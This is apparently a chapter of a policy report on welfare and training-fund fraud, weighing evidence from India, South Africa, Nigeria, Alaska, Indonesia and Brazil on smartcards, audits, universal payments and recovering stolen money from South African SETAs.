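The best evidence on these checks comes from India. In 2010 the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state of about 85 million people, agreed to introduce payment smartcards in a random order. To collect money, a recipient put the card into a device held by a village agent, who scanned the recipient's finger and paid out cash. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards first with 45 that got them at least two years later, across eight districts with a rural population of about 19 million.

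The cards covered India's job guarantee, which offers every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and a small monthly pension for people who were old, widowed or disabled. The economists measured leakage by comparing the official payment records with what households reported receiving.

Households in the job scheme earned 24 per cent more per week in the smartcard areas, while government spending did not change significantly, so less money was being lost before it reached them. The economists estimated leakage at 18 per cent with smartcards and 30.7 per cent without them. That estimate is imprecise because they had to adjust for the many households that held more than one job card, but a simpler comparison of the gap per household also suggests that leakage was lower with smartcards.

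In the areas without smartcards, about 6 per cent of pension money went missing, roughly a fifth of the rate in the job scheme. The cards cut pension losses by about half. A pensioner got a fixed amount each month, while a labourer's pay depended on how much work an official recorded. Suppose a labourer has earned 100 rupees. The official reports 150, pays her 90 and keeps 60. She might complain about the missing 10, but she never sees the report, so she doesn't know about the other 50. Only 2.6 per cent of job-scheme households in the areas without cards reported paying a bribe to collect their money, which suggests that officials preferred to steal from the taxpayer. The comparison supports the idea that a known, fixed amount is harder to steal from, although the two programmes also differed in other ways and nobody assigned them at random.

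About 11 per cent of the households in the job-scheme records did not exist, and the cards did not significantly reduce that share. The government had chosen to keep paying people without cards, so officials could go on collecting money for invented households. The improvement came because officials less often used real people's names without giving them any work or pay. The share of job cards used this way fell by 8.4 percentage points, or about a third. Allowing payments without cards also protected people who had trouble getting a card, and the economists found no sign that poorer households ended up worse off.

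The cards cost about $4 million to run in the job scheme and reduced leakage by an estimated $38.5 million a year. Other governments may do less well. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

India's government claims much larger savings, about 3.48 trillion rupees, from paying benefits directly and removing ghost and duplicate beneficiaries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an administrative figure but treats the smartcard study as support for its direction. The study shows that leakage can fall. But in Andhra Pradesh the gains went to recipients, government spending stayed the same and most of the ghosts remained, so the study is weak evidence that removing ghosts saved the treasury money.

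### When removing ghosts removes real people

The state of Jharkhand was stricter. It began requiring poor households to prove their identity with a fingerprint matched to their Aadhaar number when they collected subsidised grain from ration shops. The same three economists studied this change, again with a random rollout. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage, since a shopkeeper could still scan a customer's finger and hand over too little grain. The check also took up recipients' time, and the 23 per cent who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10 per cent less.

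In 2017 the state also used the fingerprint records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and sent the shops correspondingly less. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing stock passed some of the shortfall on to their customers. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

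Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to ghosts. The Wire reported that, in a sample survey, close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. A fund that counted every cancelled card as a ghost would have overstated the number of ghosts it had removed about eightfold.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Drèze and his co-authors, criticises the study for summarising its own results too kindly. It argues that the reforms brought "pain without gain" and that the short period of stock checks did not change this. The study's researchers defended their reading. Drèze seems right about the fingerprint check, which caused hardship and saved nothing. The stock checks did reduce theft, but the state could have spared many of the people who lost grain by writing off the old missing stock and starting the count afresh.

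After more than a decade of this research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a way to pay people when the device is offline. They also want governments to put recipients' experience ahead of savings. A cash fund could, for example, pay a person whose fingerprint check fails and investigate afterwards, unless it has another reason to doubt that she exists.

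### Releasing money only against names

Another Indian reform, in Bihar, changed when village officials running the job guarantee received money. They used to get advances based on forecast spending. Under the new system, they had to enter the workers' names and the amount each had earned before any money arrived, and their requests no longer passed through several layers of officials. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested the new system in a large field experiment, described in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020).

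Spending fell by 24 per cent while employment rose slightly. The official database contained fewer fake households. Programme officials' personal wealth also fell, which is hard to explain unless some of them had been stealing. An earlier version of the study, *E-Governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2016), found no effect on work or wages received in an independent household survey. So the saving went mainly to the treasury, whereas in Andhra Pradesh it went to the workers.

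The reform made workers wait longer for their wages. When India extended it nationwide, spending fell by 19 per cent and stayed down.

An official can still enter an invented name under this system, but he has to give a specific one, which an auditor can compare with other records. With an advance, he could spend the money first and make up an explanation later, as some of the NSF's training providers seem to have done.

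### South Africa's Covid wage relief

In 2020 South Africa's Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF) had a few weeks to launch the Temporary Employer/Employee Relief Scheme (TERS), which replaced part of the wages workers lost in the Covid lockdowns. The scheme paid R64 billion to at least 5 million workers, according to the Department of Employment and Labour's *Employment and Labour pays out KwaZulu-Natal Province workers*.

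TERS paid cash, but with few of the protections of an equal payment. The benefit was 38 to 60 per cent of a worker's salary, with a minimum of R3,500 a month, so there was no single amount that everyone knew. Employers declared the salaries and applied for the money, and in the first months 96 per cent of it went to them, to be passed on to workers. The system let one person claim for several employers and did not check salaries against what employers had declared before the pandemic. It identified employers only by their UIF reference number, so a fraudster with a valid number could invent both the staff and their pay.

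The Auditor-General's office (AGSA) started its audit before the financial year ended. It began planning in May 2020, did most of its fieldwork from June and published its first findings on 2 September. The auditors compared the payments with other government databases, such as the population register and the prison records. The table, based on AGSA's *First Covid 19 special report*, lists some of what they flagged in payments up to the end of June.

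| Problem | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recipients recorded as being in prison | R0.2 million |
| Recipients under 15 | R0.2 million |
| Recipients recorded as dead | R0.4 million |
| Invalid identity numbers | R30.1 million |
| Claims paid above the amount due | R84.2 million |
| Recipients with other state income, such as a pension or salary | R140.6 million |
| Claims paid below the amount due | R250.9 million |

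Payments to dead people and prisoners came to less than R1 million, far less than workers lost through underpayments. The auditors also found R1.37 billion that the system showed as paid without an invoice. The UIF said it could link the invoices to the payments, so this may be only a fault in the records, but the auditors could not match them all.

Soon after the findings, the department suspended four of the UIF's top officials (Nicolson, 2020, *UIF bosses suspended as auditor-general details Covid-19 relief chaos*). It also stopped new payments while it improved the checks, which must have hurt honest workers waiting for money. By October the UIF had recovered about R3.4 billion, and auditors were flagging far fewer payments, according to AGSA's *Second special report on the financial management of government's covid-19 initiatives*.

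It is still unclear how much fraudsters took. The UIF hired audit firms to trace the payments, and The Post's *R3.4 billion voluntarily returned to UIF* gives their results for the first R14.1 billion. The firms accepted R12.8 billion as accurate and suspected fraud in R387 million, less than 3 per cent, while the UIF had recovered R918 million. Later, the Mail & Guardian reported that the firms had checked R34.7 billion and that the UIF had recovered R2.5 billion in fraudulent payments. The SIU's estimate is higher. In February 2025 it told parliament that it was starting work on 1,100 entities from which the state might recover R7.2 billion, though it had recovered only R229 million, according to Durban Local's *SIU recovers R229 million in UIF Ters payment probe* (2025). If all R7.2 billion was improper, it would be about 11 per cent of what TERS paid.

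Individual cases show how easily a fraudster could add ghost employees to a claim. One company director allegedly claimed for 56 employees and then raised the number to 1,198, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). In another case, the UIF paid a construction company R9.8 million for 673 alleged employees, and the SIU found that its owner had paid none of them (SAnews' *SIU granted freezing order on UIF-TERS obtained property* (2026)). Some of those listed had never worked there.

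Many ghost workers had the identities of real people. The Special Investigating Unit (2026) describes an alleged fraud of R26.9 million in Mpumalanga in which people gave their personal details to scammers who promised special grants or free driving licences. One woman struggled to get maternity benefits, and nearly went without them, because a company had already claimed TERS money in her name.

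Recovery from organised fraudsters has been slow. In December 2026 the SIU announced that it had won forfeiture of a farm linked to a syndicate that took R148.4 million. SAnews' *SIU obtains TERS fraud related forfeiture order* (2026) puts the farm's purchase price at R1.4 million. The state will sell the farm nearly five years after the payments that financed its purchase.

South Africa also paid a flat grant of R350 a month to unemployed adults with no other income, and AGSA audited it at the same time. The auditors found nobody who had received more than R350. By the end of August 2020 they had flagged 67,770 recipients who might have had other income, only 0.32 per cent of approvals. The true share was surely higher, since no database records informal cash earnings.

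The grant's main weakness was that it excluded eligible people. The agency that paid it rejected about a third of applications each month, using databases that were sometimes out of date. It later reversed 0.92 million of the 2.95 million rejections it had made by the end of August. Some eligible people probably never challenged their rejection, so the number of wrongful rejections may be higher. The fixed amount seems to have prevented overpayment, but the income test excluded far more people than the auditors found wrongly included on the list.

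The UIF used one lesson from TERS soon afterwards, in a scheme for people whose workplaces had been damaged. Employers still applied, but the money went straight into workers' bank accounts, according to the South African Government. This stops employers from keeping real workers' money. It does less to prevent claims for ghost workers, since a fraudster can open accounts in their names.

### Nigeria's suspended minister

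Cash can also be diverted before it reaches recipients. Nigeria's National Social Investment Programme Agency ran cash transfers and other programmes for poor people under the ministry of humanitarian affairs. In January 2024 President Bola Tinubu suspended the minister, Betta Edu, who was accused of redirecting about 585 million naira (some $663,000) of grant money into a private bank account, according to OCCRP's *Nigerian Poverty Alleviation Minister Suspended On Corruption Charges* (2024). Edu denied it, and her office said the account belonged to a project accountant who would distribute the money to vulnerable people.

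The treasury had not carried out the transfer. According to JURIST's *Nigeria suspends minister of humanitarian affairs and poverty alleviation* (2024), Nigeria's financial regulations forbid anyone to pay public money into a private account and treat an officer who does so as having intended fraud. This rule is useful because a payment clerk can apply it without knowing whether the minister is honest. A cash programme eventually has to pay private accounts, but it should pay the amount due to each recipient into that recipient's own account rather than pay the money into one employee's account.

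Investigators were also questioning the agency's head, Halima Shehu, over 37.1 billion naira, more than 60 times as much, and investigating Edu's predecessor. Tinubu ordered the anti-corruption commission to examine all the ministry's transactions and asked a panel to review how the programmes handled money (Elumoye, 2024, *Tinubu Suspends Humanitarian Affairs Minister, Betta Edu*). He also suspended the agency's programmes, initially for six weeks, so recipients went without money because of officials' alleged misconduct.

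In April 2024 the commission announced that it had recovered 32.7 billion naira and $445,000 in its investigation of the ministry. The recovery does not establish who was guilty. Six months after the suspension, the public still did not know the outcome of the case against Edu, according to Leadership's *Betta Edu*. Tinubu appointed a new minister that October.

Equal payments alone would not have prevented any of this. Recipients can report a missing payment only if they know they are on the list and when the money is due. If a programme reaches only some poor households in some months, officials can easily explain away any missing payment.

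### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. The state first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck this down, and every recipient now gets the same amount. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay, and some people with criminal convictions do not qualify.

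For over 30 years the state calculated the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. Residents strongly defended the dividend. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 per cent said no.

Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each person got $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend was ordinary spending, which the legislature had to approve annually and the governor could veto. Its size has been an election issue since then. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the old formula and repay what people had lost, but the legislature did not fully agree. In 2022 residents received $3,284, including an energy payment. The money started to arrive in September,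 earlier than usual and some weeks before Dunleavy won re-election. High oil prices explain much of that amount, but the timing probably helped him. By 2025 the dividend had fallen to $1,000.

Alaska supports the claim that people notice when a universal payment shrinks, since no governor could have halved its dividend quietly. But residents mostly watch the size of the cheque, and a candidate can please them by promising more than the fund can afford or by cutting schools to pay for it. Voters who defend the dividend may also take little interest in how the fund chooses its investments. Alaska is a favourable case because it has fewer than 750,000 residents and good records, so its success is weak evidence that a poorer country could keep nonexistent recipients off a list of 50 million.

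### Giving citizens the oil money

In 2003 the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria distribute its oil revenue directly to its citizens. Todd Moss, then at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, later promoted a general version called "oil to cash". The government would pay the revenue out in equal, regular amounts and tax part of it back. Officials would control less money, and citizens who paid tax would have a stronger reason to ask how the government spent it.

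The people who now profit from the oil money would have to agree to direct cash payments. Even if they did, they could try to capture the payment system.

A governing party could start with the register of recipients, enrolling its own districts quickly and opposition districts slowly. It would not need to refuse anyone, because a shortage of enrolment machines in opposition districts would cause enough delay and look like ordinary incompetence.

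The payment contract could also be captured, or the contractor could gain power over the state. In 2012 South Africa's social grants agency hired a company called Cash Paymaster Services to deliver its grants. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2013 that the award was invalid, but it let the company keep paying so that recipients would still get their grants. The agency failed to arrange a replacement in time. In March 2017 the court had to extend the unlawful contract by a year, because about 17 million grants would otherwise have stopped. Sister companies also sold loans, insurance and airtime to recipients and deducted the cost from their grants. A contractor becomes harder to dismiss as more people depend on it. A fund can reduce this risk by keeping the register of recipients itself, using several payment companies and letting people choose among them.

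Timing is the easiest part for a government to exploit. Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed over how much mining money they would give each citizen, with one promising 1 million tugriks and the other 1.5 million. The government later paid out cash from a new fund, partly by borrowing against future mining income, and stopped soon after the 2012 election. Everyone got the same amount and knew what it was, so the scheme was fair by those tests, but it was still close to buying votes. A law can help by fixing the formula and payment dates and barring changes in the months before an election. Monthly payments also give a government less to show off than one large cheque.

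### An invented example with a million eligible people

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country has 2.5 million adults, and a million of them have lost their work or much of their income. The government can pay R1,000 a month either to those million people or to every adult. The table assumes that it is harder for people to prove they are in need than to prove they exist, so the targeted payment wrongly excludes 15 per cent of eligible people and the universal payment 2 per cent.

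| | Targeted payment | Universal payment |
|---|---|---|
| People in need who get paid | 850,000 | 980,000 |
| People in need left out | 150,000 | 20,000 |
| Other real people paid | 110,000 (wrongly) | 1,470,000 (as intended) |
| Ghosts paid | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Total paid each month | R1,000 million | R2,500 million |
| Administration each month | R60 million | R37.5 million |
| Bribes to get on the list, paid once | R50 million | R5 million |

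The universal payment looks better in most respects. It leaves out far fewer people in need, and ghost recipients make up 2 per cent of its list instead of 4 per cent. Bribes fall by 90 per cent because hardly anyone needs an official's favour. But it has more ghosts in total and costs well over twice as much.

If the government spent the targeted scheme's R1,060 million on a universal payment instead, it could pay each adult about R409. People in need would then receive about R401 million a month, compared with R850 million under the targeted scheme, even after losses to ghost recipients and bribes. On a fixed budget, the universal payment would give eligible people more in total only if targeting excluded more than half of them. Resistance to corruption is therefore not enough to justify paying everyone.

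Taxes can change this result. Suppose the government pays everyone R1,000 and recovers 90 per cent of what it gives to people who are not in need. The net cost falls to about R1,215 million, only 15 per cent more than the targeted scheme, and 130,000 more people in need get their money. But the tax service must know what people earn, and taxpayers can bribe its officials too. The universal payment therefore suits a country with an honest tax service much better than one where most people work for unrecorded cash.

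An auditor who compared the total number of names on the universal list with the census would find nothing wrong. In the example, both figures are exactly 2.5 million, because the list's 50,000 ghosts offset the 50,000 real adults it leaves out. To find both errors, the fund would need one random sample of names from the list, to check whether those people exist, and another of households from a map, to ask whether everyone there was paid.

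## Auditing the fund and acting on what is found

The audit findings that make the news often reveal the least about theft, and a fund can recover money only if someone acts on what auditors find.

### How to read a SETA's audit

The Auditor-General gives each SETA one of five results. The best is a clean audit, which means that the accounts are reliable and she has no serious criticism of the SETA's performance report or its compliance with the law. If the accounts are reliable but she does have such criticism, the result is an unqualified opinion with findings. A qualified opinion is the next level down and means that the accounts are reliable except in areas she names. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong as a whole, and a disclaimer means that she could not get enough evidence to judge them.

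| Part of the audit | What a reader learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Whether the accounts are reliable | Whether the spending was honest or useful |
| Basis for qualification | Which amounts are wrong or lack evidence | Whether anyone took money |
| Performance findings | Whether evidence supports the results the SETA reported | Whether the training was any good |
| Irregular expenditure | How much spending broke a rule | Whether the SETA lost anything |
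| Material irregularities | Which breaches caused or will probably cause serious loss or harm | Who gained |

A SETA that wasted half its budget could still get an unqualified audit opinion if it recorded the waste accurately. In March 2026, Auditor-General Tsakani Maluleke complained that public bodies use such opinions to mask deeper financial failures, according to EWN's *Public sector uses unqualified audit reports to mask financial failures, notes AG* (2026).

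Headline figures for irregular expenditure are often running totals that include every unresolved breach from earlier years. Daily Maverick reports that the construction SETA (CETA) had a total of R871.4 million in May 2026, but its administrator put the latest addition at R63,000. An item leaves the total when the SETA recovers the money, writes it off or gets the breach condoned. According to SAnews' *Skills funding must be measured by learner outcomes* (2026), Manamela warned parliament that a shrinking total does not prove that anyone recovered money. He wants public bodies to report recoveries and write-offs separately.

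### Results across the 21 SETAs

The SETAs' audit results as a group are hard to establish. Ngcobo (2025), in *Higher Education programme receives unqualified audit; Minister Manamela hails strong financial controls*, reports Manamela as saying that 39 per cent of SETAs had clean audits for 2024–25 and another 25 per cent had unqualified opinions with findings. These percentages can't describe the 21 SETAs, since 8 of 21 is 38 per cent and 9 of 21 is 43 per cent. They do fit 28, the number of bodies that auditors counted in the higher education portfolio, excluding universities and colleges, in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Higher Education and Training portfolio audit outcomes presentation*. If Manamela was quoting the portfolio's results, 11 bodies had clean audits, 7 had unqualified opinions with findings, and the other 10 had worse results or unfinished audits.

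The most recent count for SETAs alone is older, apparently from 2023–24. Inside Education's *CETA and EWSETA face scrutiny in Parliament* reported in February 2025 that 14 SETAs had unqualified audits, which would leave a third with a qualified opinion or worse. The count is rough, because the article seems to include CETA among the 14 while also reporting that CETA had received three qualified opinions in a row.

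Some SETAs receive poor audit opinions for years. According to SA Policy Space, a site that summarises committee meetings, merSETA received its third consecutive qualified opinion for 2024–25, and CETA received its fourth.

### Missing documents at the education SETA

The SETA for education and training (ETDP SETA) reported spending R637,646,000 on discretionary grants in 2024–25. The Auditor-General wrote that she was "unable to obtain sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for this amount. Daily Investor's *R638 million vanished without a trace* (2026) quotes her sentence, but a lack of audit evidence does not show that the money vanished.

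Her staff had tested only a sample of the payments. If documents are missing for much of a sample, an auditor can't assume that the untested payments are any better, so she may withhold her opinion on the whole amount. Accountants call this a limitation of scope. ETDP SETA said the auditors had asked for documents on 179 transactions worth R116 million, or 18 per cent of the total.

Maqhina reports in *ETDP SETA faces scrutiny over R637 million audit due to accounting error* that, according to the SETA, the records were late because each business unit had kept its own timesheets, but everything was handed over between 11 June and 26 July 2025. The auditors told parliament in April 2026 that they still did not have the documents. A signed delivery list would show whether they had received them.

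The dispute also covers R42 million in student stipends. The SETA recorded this money in May 2024 as an accrual, an expense owed but not yet paid, and reversed the entry in July 2025. The SETA attributed this to human error, according to Parliament of South Africa (2026). One member of parliament called it criminality, while an official from the Auditor-General's office said that nobody could tell whether the SETA had paid the money out. Bank statements should show whether it did. If the money never left the account, somebody should also ask whether students waited 14 months for stipends that the SETA owed them.

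So far the ETDP SETA finding shows disorder rather than theft.

### Overstated results at the banking SETA

BankSETA, which serves the banking sector, got an unqualified opinion for the same year. It had reported that 4,331 employed people completed its special projects, but the auditors found evidence for only 3,433, according to Daily Maverick's *Auditor-General flags severe financial oversight issues at banking Seta*. About a fifth of the claimed completions had no support.

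Those 898 people may have finished without the right paperwork, dropped out or never existed. The target was only 2,052, so BankSETA had little need to exaggerate, and carelessness seems more likely than deception. On its own, the finding shows unreliable reporting.

Elsewhere, BankSETA's annual report contains much better evidence of theft. BankSETA confirmed R23.2 million in fruitless and wasteful expenditure, mostly because outside organisations had misrepresented the training they had done or used grants for other purposes. Criminals took R4.25 million of this through bank payment fraud. BankSETA had recorded these losses, so they did not make its accounts wrong. A reader who looked only at the audit opinions would have worried about ETDP SETA, where nobody has confirmed a theft, and missed the confirmed theft at BankSETA.

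### Dead and duplicated learners

Auditors found that merSETA still listed dead people as beneficiaries and had funded some learners more than once. Molefe reports in *AG flags persistent governance issues at Merseta* that they blamed the lack of a system for sharing data between SETAs. *At least 23000 students are double-dipping at Setas* (Tonight, 2023) reports an audit that found more than 25,000 people enrolled in learnerships at several SETAs at the same time in 2022–23 (the headline gives a lower number). The doubtful identity numbers later found at ETDP SETA are a similar problem.

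Such matches are leads for an investigator, because they can have innocent explanations. A learner can die halfway through a course, a clerk can mistype one digit of an identity number, and two SETAs can each pay for a different part of someone's training. The investigator needs to check whether a SETA paid for training that supposedly took place after the learner's death, or paid two providers for the same person in the same month. If many of the suspicious names come from one provider, fraud becomes much more likely. The published findings do not include these details, so they show disorder and a good opportunity for theft but do not prove theft.

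### Two confirmed losses at CETA

CETA paid about R13.26 million for a system to record learners' attendance by fingerprint and pay their stipends, but the system never fully worked. It also paid about R15.75 million for an artisan project that did not deliver the intended benefits. The Auditor-General classed both as material irregularities, and SAnews reports that Manamela put the losses at roughly R29 million.

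The findings show that the public suffered a serious loss at CETA, whereas nobody has established a loss at ETDP SETA. They do not show theft, because the supplier may have failed to deliver through incompetence rather than dishonesty, and CETA may have specified the fingerprint system badly.

### Do audits reduce corruption?

There is good experimental evidence that audits reduce corruption, though it comes mostly from local government. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, he told a random selection of them that government auditors would definitely check the project, compared with the normal chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would then present their findings at an open village meeting.

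Officials' records could not show how much they had stolen, so Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials used. He used these estimates and surveys of local prices and wages to calculate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages with the normal chance of an audit, roughly 28 per cent of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut this by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

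Even in the audited villages, about a fifth of the money disappeared, probably in part because the auditors mostly found procedural breaches, which rarely lead to punishment. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, perhaps because auditors would find this harder to object to.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) compared towns whose results came out before the 2004 elections with towns with similar levels of corruption whose results came out afterwards. Where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, publication before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was stronger in towns with a local radio station, where honest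 mayors also gained from a good report.

Eric Avis joined them for a later study, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018). The lottery had picked some towns more than once, so the economists could compare towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. They used a model of mayors' behaviour to separate the possible causes, and concluded that audits worked mostly by making mayors expect worse consequences outside elections, such as prosecution, and much less by leading voters to remove corrupt mayors.

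An audit can therefore deter even an unelected board member if he expects to lose his job or go to court, but less so if he has seen other people's cases end without consequences. The 8 per cent reduction is fairly small, and it comes from a country where prosecutors followed up some of the findings.

A training fund could copy the lottery. A SETA knows that the Auditor-General will come every year, but a training provider may never meet an auditor. Suppose a fund has 200 active grants and draws 20 of them in public each year for an unannounced visit and calls to learners. A provider with a three-year grant would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit. Olken's road samples suggest that the visitors should measure what the provider delivered before they look at its paperwork.

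Audits can also make officials behave worse in some respects. *Distortion by Audit* (2017), by Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz, examines public purchasing in Chile. Auditors there found more breaches in open auctions than in direct contracts because auctions have more steps to get wrong, and audited bodies then used auctions less. South Africa's long procurement rules could have the same effect if auditors count breaches without asking how much each one cost.

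### Eight years to recover R2.7 million

Rubicon Communications, the clothing trainer that spent its NSF advance before any learners arrived, is a good test of what happens after somebody finds a problem, because the amount was small, the recipient was well known and she admitted early that she owed the money. Sibanyoni's *The fashion icon, her husband, the NSF and the SIU* gives most of the chronology.

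| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The NSF approves R4.1 million to train 100 people |
| Late 2018 | It pays Rubicon R2.7 million, which is gone by 31 December |
| May 2019 | Learners complain in writing to the provincial government |
| June 2019 | Rubicon's owner tells the NSF that training has to stop and promises to repay |
| February 2020 | The NSF demands the money within 21 days |
| 2022 | Nexus recommends recovery; the NSF hands its report to the Hawks, a police unit for serious crime |
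| March 2025 | The president authorises an SIU investigation |
| February 2026 | The owner agrees to repay the money with interest |

The owner, Hangwani Nengovhela, is a fashion designer who has dressed cabinet ministers. About R700,000 of the grant went to loan repayments, R500,000 to cash withdrawals and R164,000 to school fees, while about R290,000 paid for machines. Her husband, who says he ran the project, denies that they misspent the money and says it paid for equipment and stipends. The SIU told parliament that Rubicon trained nobody. Some learners remembered at most four to six weeks of proper teaching, and said they had signed attendance registers for classes that never took place.

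The NSF missed several easy chances to stop the payment. Rubicon's accreditation had lapsed before the fund approved the grant. Rubicon also claimed in its proposal to have the support of the University of the Witwatersrand, which has no fashion course and says nobody from the fund asked about it.

The slowest part came after everyone knew the project had failed. By June 2019 the owner had told the NSF that training was over and that she would repay, but it took more than six and a half years to get a signed agreement. In its 2022–23 annual report, the fund planned to hire a tracing agent to find Rubicon's directors. A year later the state attorney was still preparing to ask a court for judgment. In 2024 Nengovhela's fashion label was a listed sponsor of a public awards show, so difficulty in finding her can't explain the delay.

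She agreed to pay R74,772 a month. At that rate, repaying the original sum will take about three years, so the last payment will reach the fund more than a decade after the NSF paid the money out. The SIU has since referred the case to prosecutors and asked for disciplinary action against the officials who were supposed to monitor the contract, according to Molefe. As far as the published accounts show, the learners have received neither the qualification nor a replacement course.

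### Claims that expire

The Rubicon money is being recovered, but CETA's claim against the supplier of the R15.75 million artisan project has reportedly prescribed, meaning it expired because CETA waited too long. South African law generally gives a creditor three years to sue over an ordinary contract. If the report is right, the supplier may keep money that the state could have recovered in court, even if everyone agrees the project failed.

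Manamela has asked CETA to explain what it did about the claim and what options remain. A criminal case may still be possible if there was fraud, and CETA could try to recover the loss from officials who let the deadline pass, but both are harder than suing the supplier on time would have been.

A fund can keep its claims from expiring fairly cheaply. Serving a summons stops the time limit for suing, and a written admission of the debt restarts it. The fund's lawyers could therefore list every failed contract with the date the claim expires, and sue automatically if there is no signed admission six months before that date. The auditor could check the list each year. Waiting for a forensic report before suing is risky, because the report may take longer than the law allows.

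The SIU's recoveries suggest that success also depends heavily on who has the money. SAnews' *Manamela commits to implement SIU recommendations* (2026) lists more than R2 billion in recoveries for the student aid scheme, against Rubicon's R2.7 million for the NSF. The R2 billion came from universities and public colleges, many of which still held aid they had never allocated to students. A public college can't hide its bank account or spend the money on school fees. Recovering a grant from a private company that has already spent it is much harder, so similar results are unlikely in the NSF cases.

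The Auditor-General, who presses officials to act on material irregularities, had 292 such cases across government in 2023–24 and resolved 140 of them the following year, according to The Citizen's *AG states 88% of government expenditure under control of mismanaged departments*. "Resolved" can mean that officials improved their controls or disciplined someone, so these figures don't show how much money was recovered.

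### Putting a SETA under an administrator

The minister can dissolve a board that can't or won't act on an audit. Manamela dissolved the boards of CETA, Services SETA and the local government SETA in August 2025. An administrator at each took over the powers of both the board and the chief executive.

His reasons were strong. Manamela (2025) told parliament in *Opening remarks to the Portfolio Committee on Higher Education* that a law firm's forensic report had described irregular procurement at Services SETA in 2022, and that the SETA had left the report's recommendations "largely unattended". CETA's divided board could not reach a quorum. Disciplining individuals would have been slow because the boards responsible for discipline were part of the problem.

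But CETA had already been under administration from 2020 to 2022. By 2024 it again had wasteful spending and complaints of interference, and its qualified audit opinion for 2025–26 appears to be its fifth in a row. An administrator can replace managers and cancel contracts, but after they leave, the SETA gets a new board through the same appointment process and keeps many of the same staff.

The second administration has had mixed results. CETA met 58 of its 68 performance targets in 2025–26, but it spent R336 million more than it received, and its cash fell from about R1 billion to R607 million. At that rate, the remaining cash would last about a year and a half. Part of the deficit may be a good sign, because the administrator, Oupa Nkoane, says CETA still gets invoices for projects from three or four years ago, and honest suppliers should be paid. He also says staff have been selling accreditation.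 About 1,120 providers claim CETA accreditation, but its database lists only 480.

Nkoane told parliament that 11 people had faced disciplinary action, but CETA's human resources manager later said the number was seven. Either number is more than many SETAs can report, though charging an official only begins a disciplinary case.

In late 2025, the Auditor-General's office reported better financial controls at Services SETA and fewer problems with its records of grant commitments, according to the Mail & Guardian. These findings covered the previous financial year, which ended before the administrator arrived, so he probably deserves little of the credit. The audit opinion for his first year was still qualified.

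Administrators need supervision too. Nkoane received a package of R3 million a year, R500,000 more than the department had proposed, before anyone there had approved it. A subordinate authorised the payments. "When the department was not responding, I considered it as a yes," Nkoane explained. The department accepted blame for the delay, and he has started paying money back. He had gone three months without a salary, so he doesn't appear to have set out to steal from CETA, but a board would probably have stopped the payments.

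According to the Parliament of South Africa, the department also admitted that it had no policy for headhunting administrators, although it had recruited all three that way. For the local government SETA, the department chose its own deputy director-general, who had overseen the whole SETA system since 2013. He knew the system well but shared responsibility for supervising it while the problems grew.

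Manamela now wants a verified assessment of each SETA before its administration ends. Someone outside the department should do it, since the department chose the administrators and will want to report success. The assessment should include a date for a second one, perhaps two years later, because CETA's trouble returned only after its first administrator left.

### Does stealing from a fund pay?

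Economists often treat the decision to steal as a calculation, following Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Stealing is worthwhile if the gain is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by the cost of that punishment. If someone can steal R1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, the punishment has to cost him more than R10 million to deter him.

A provider that steals from the fund is punished only if the fund notices the theft, decides to pursue it and wins. Suppose a provider takes a R2.7 million advance and does no training. If the fund notices half of such cases, pursues half of those and wins 40 per cent of the cases it pursues, the provider has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay. The table uses these invented chances and assumes that the provider would have to pay R4 million, including interest and legal costs.

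| What the fund does | Chance of having to pay | Average cost to the provider | Average profit from stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows up weakly, as above | 10% | R0.4 million | R2.3 million |
| Notices every case, but changes nothing else | 20% | R0.8 million | R1.9 million |
| Gets each of the three steps right 80% of the time | 51% | R2.0 million | R0.7 million |
| Does the same, and bans the provider from contracts worth R1.5 million to it | 51% | R2.8 million | –R0.1 million |

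Perfect detection barely reduces the profit if nobody follows up, which is roughly South Africa's situation. The table also suggests that repayment alone can't deter a provider unless it is very likely to be enforced, because a provider who isn't made to repay keeps everything.

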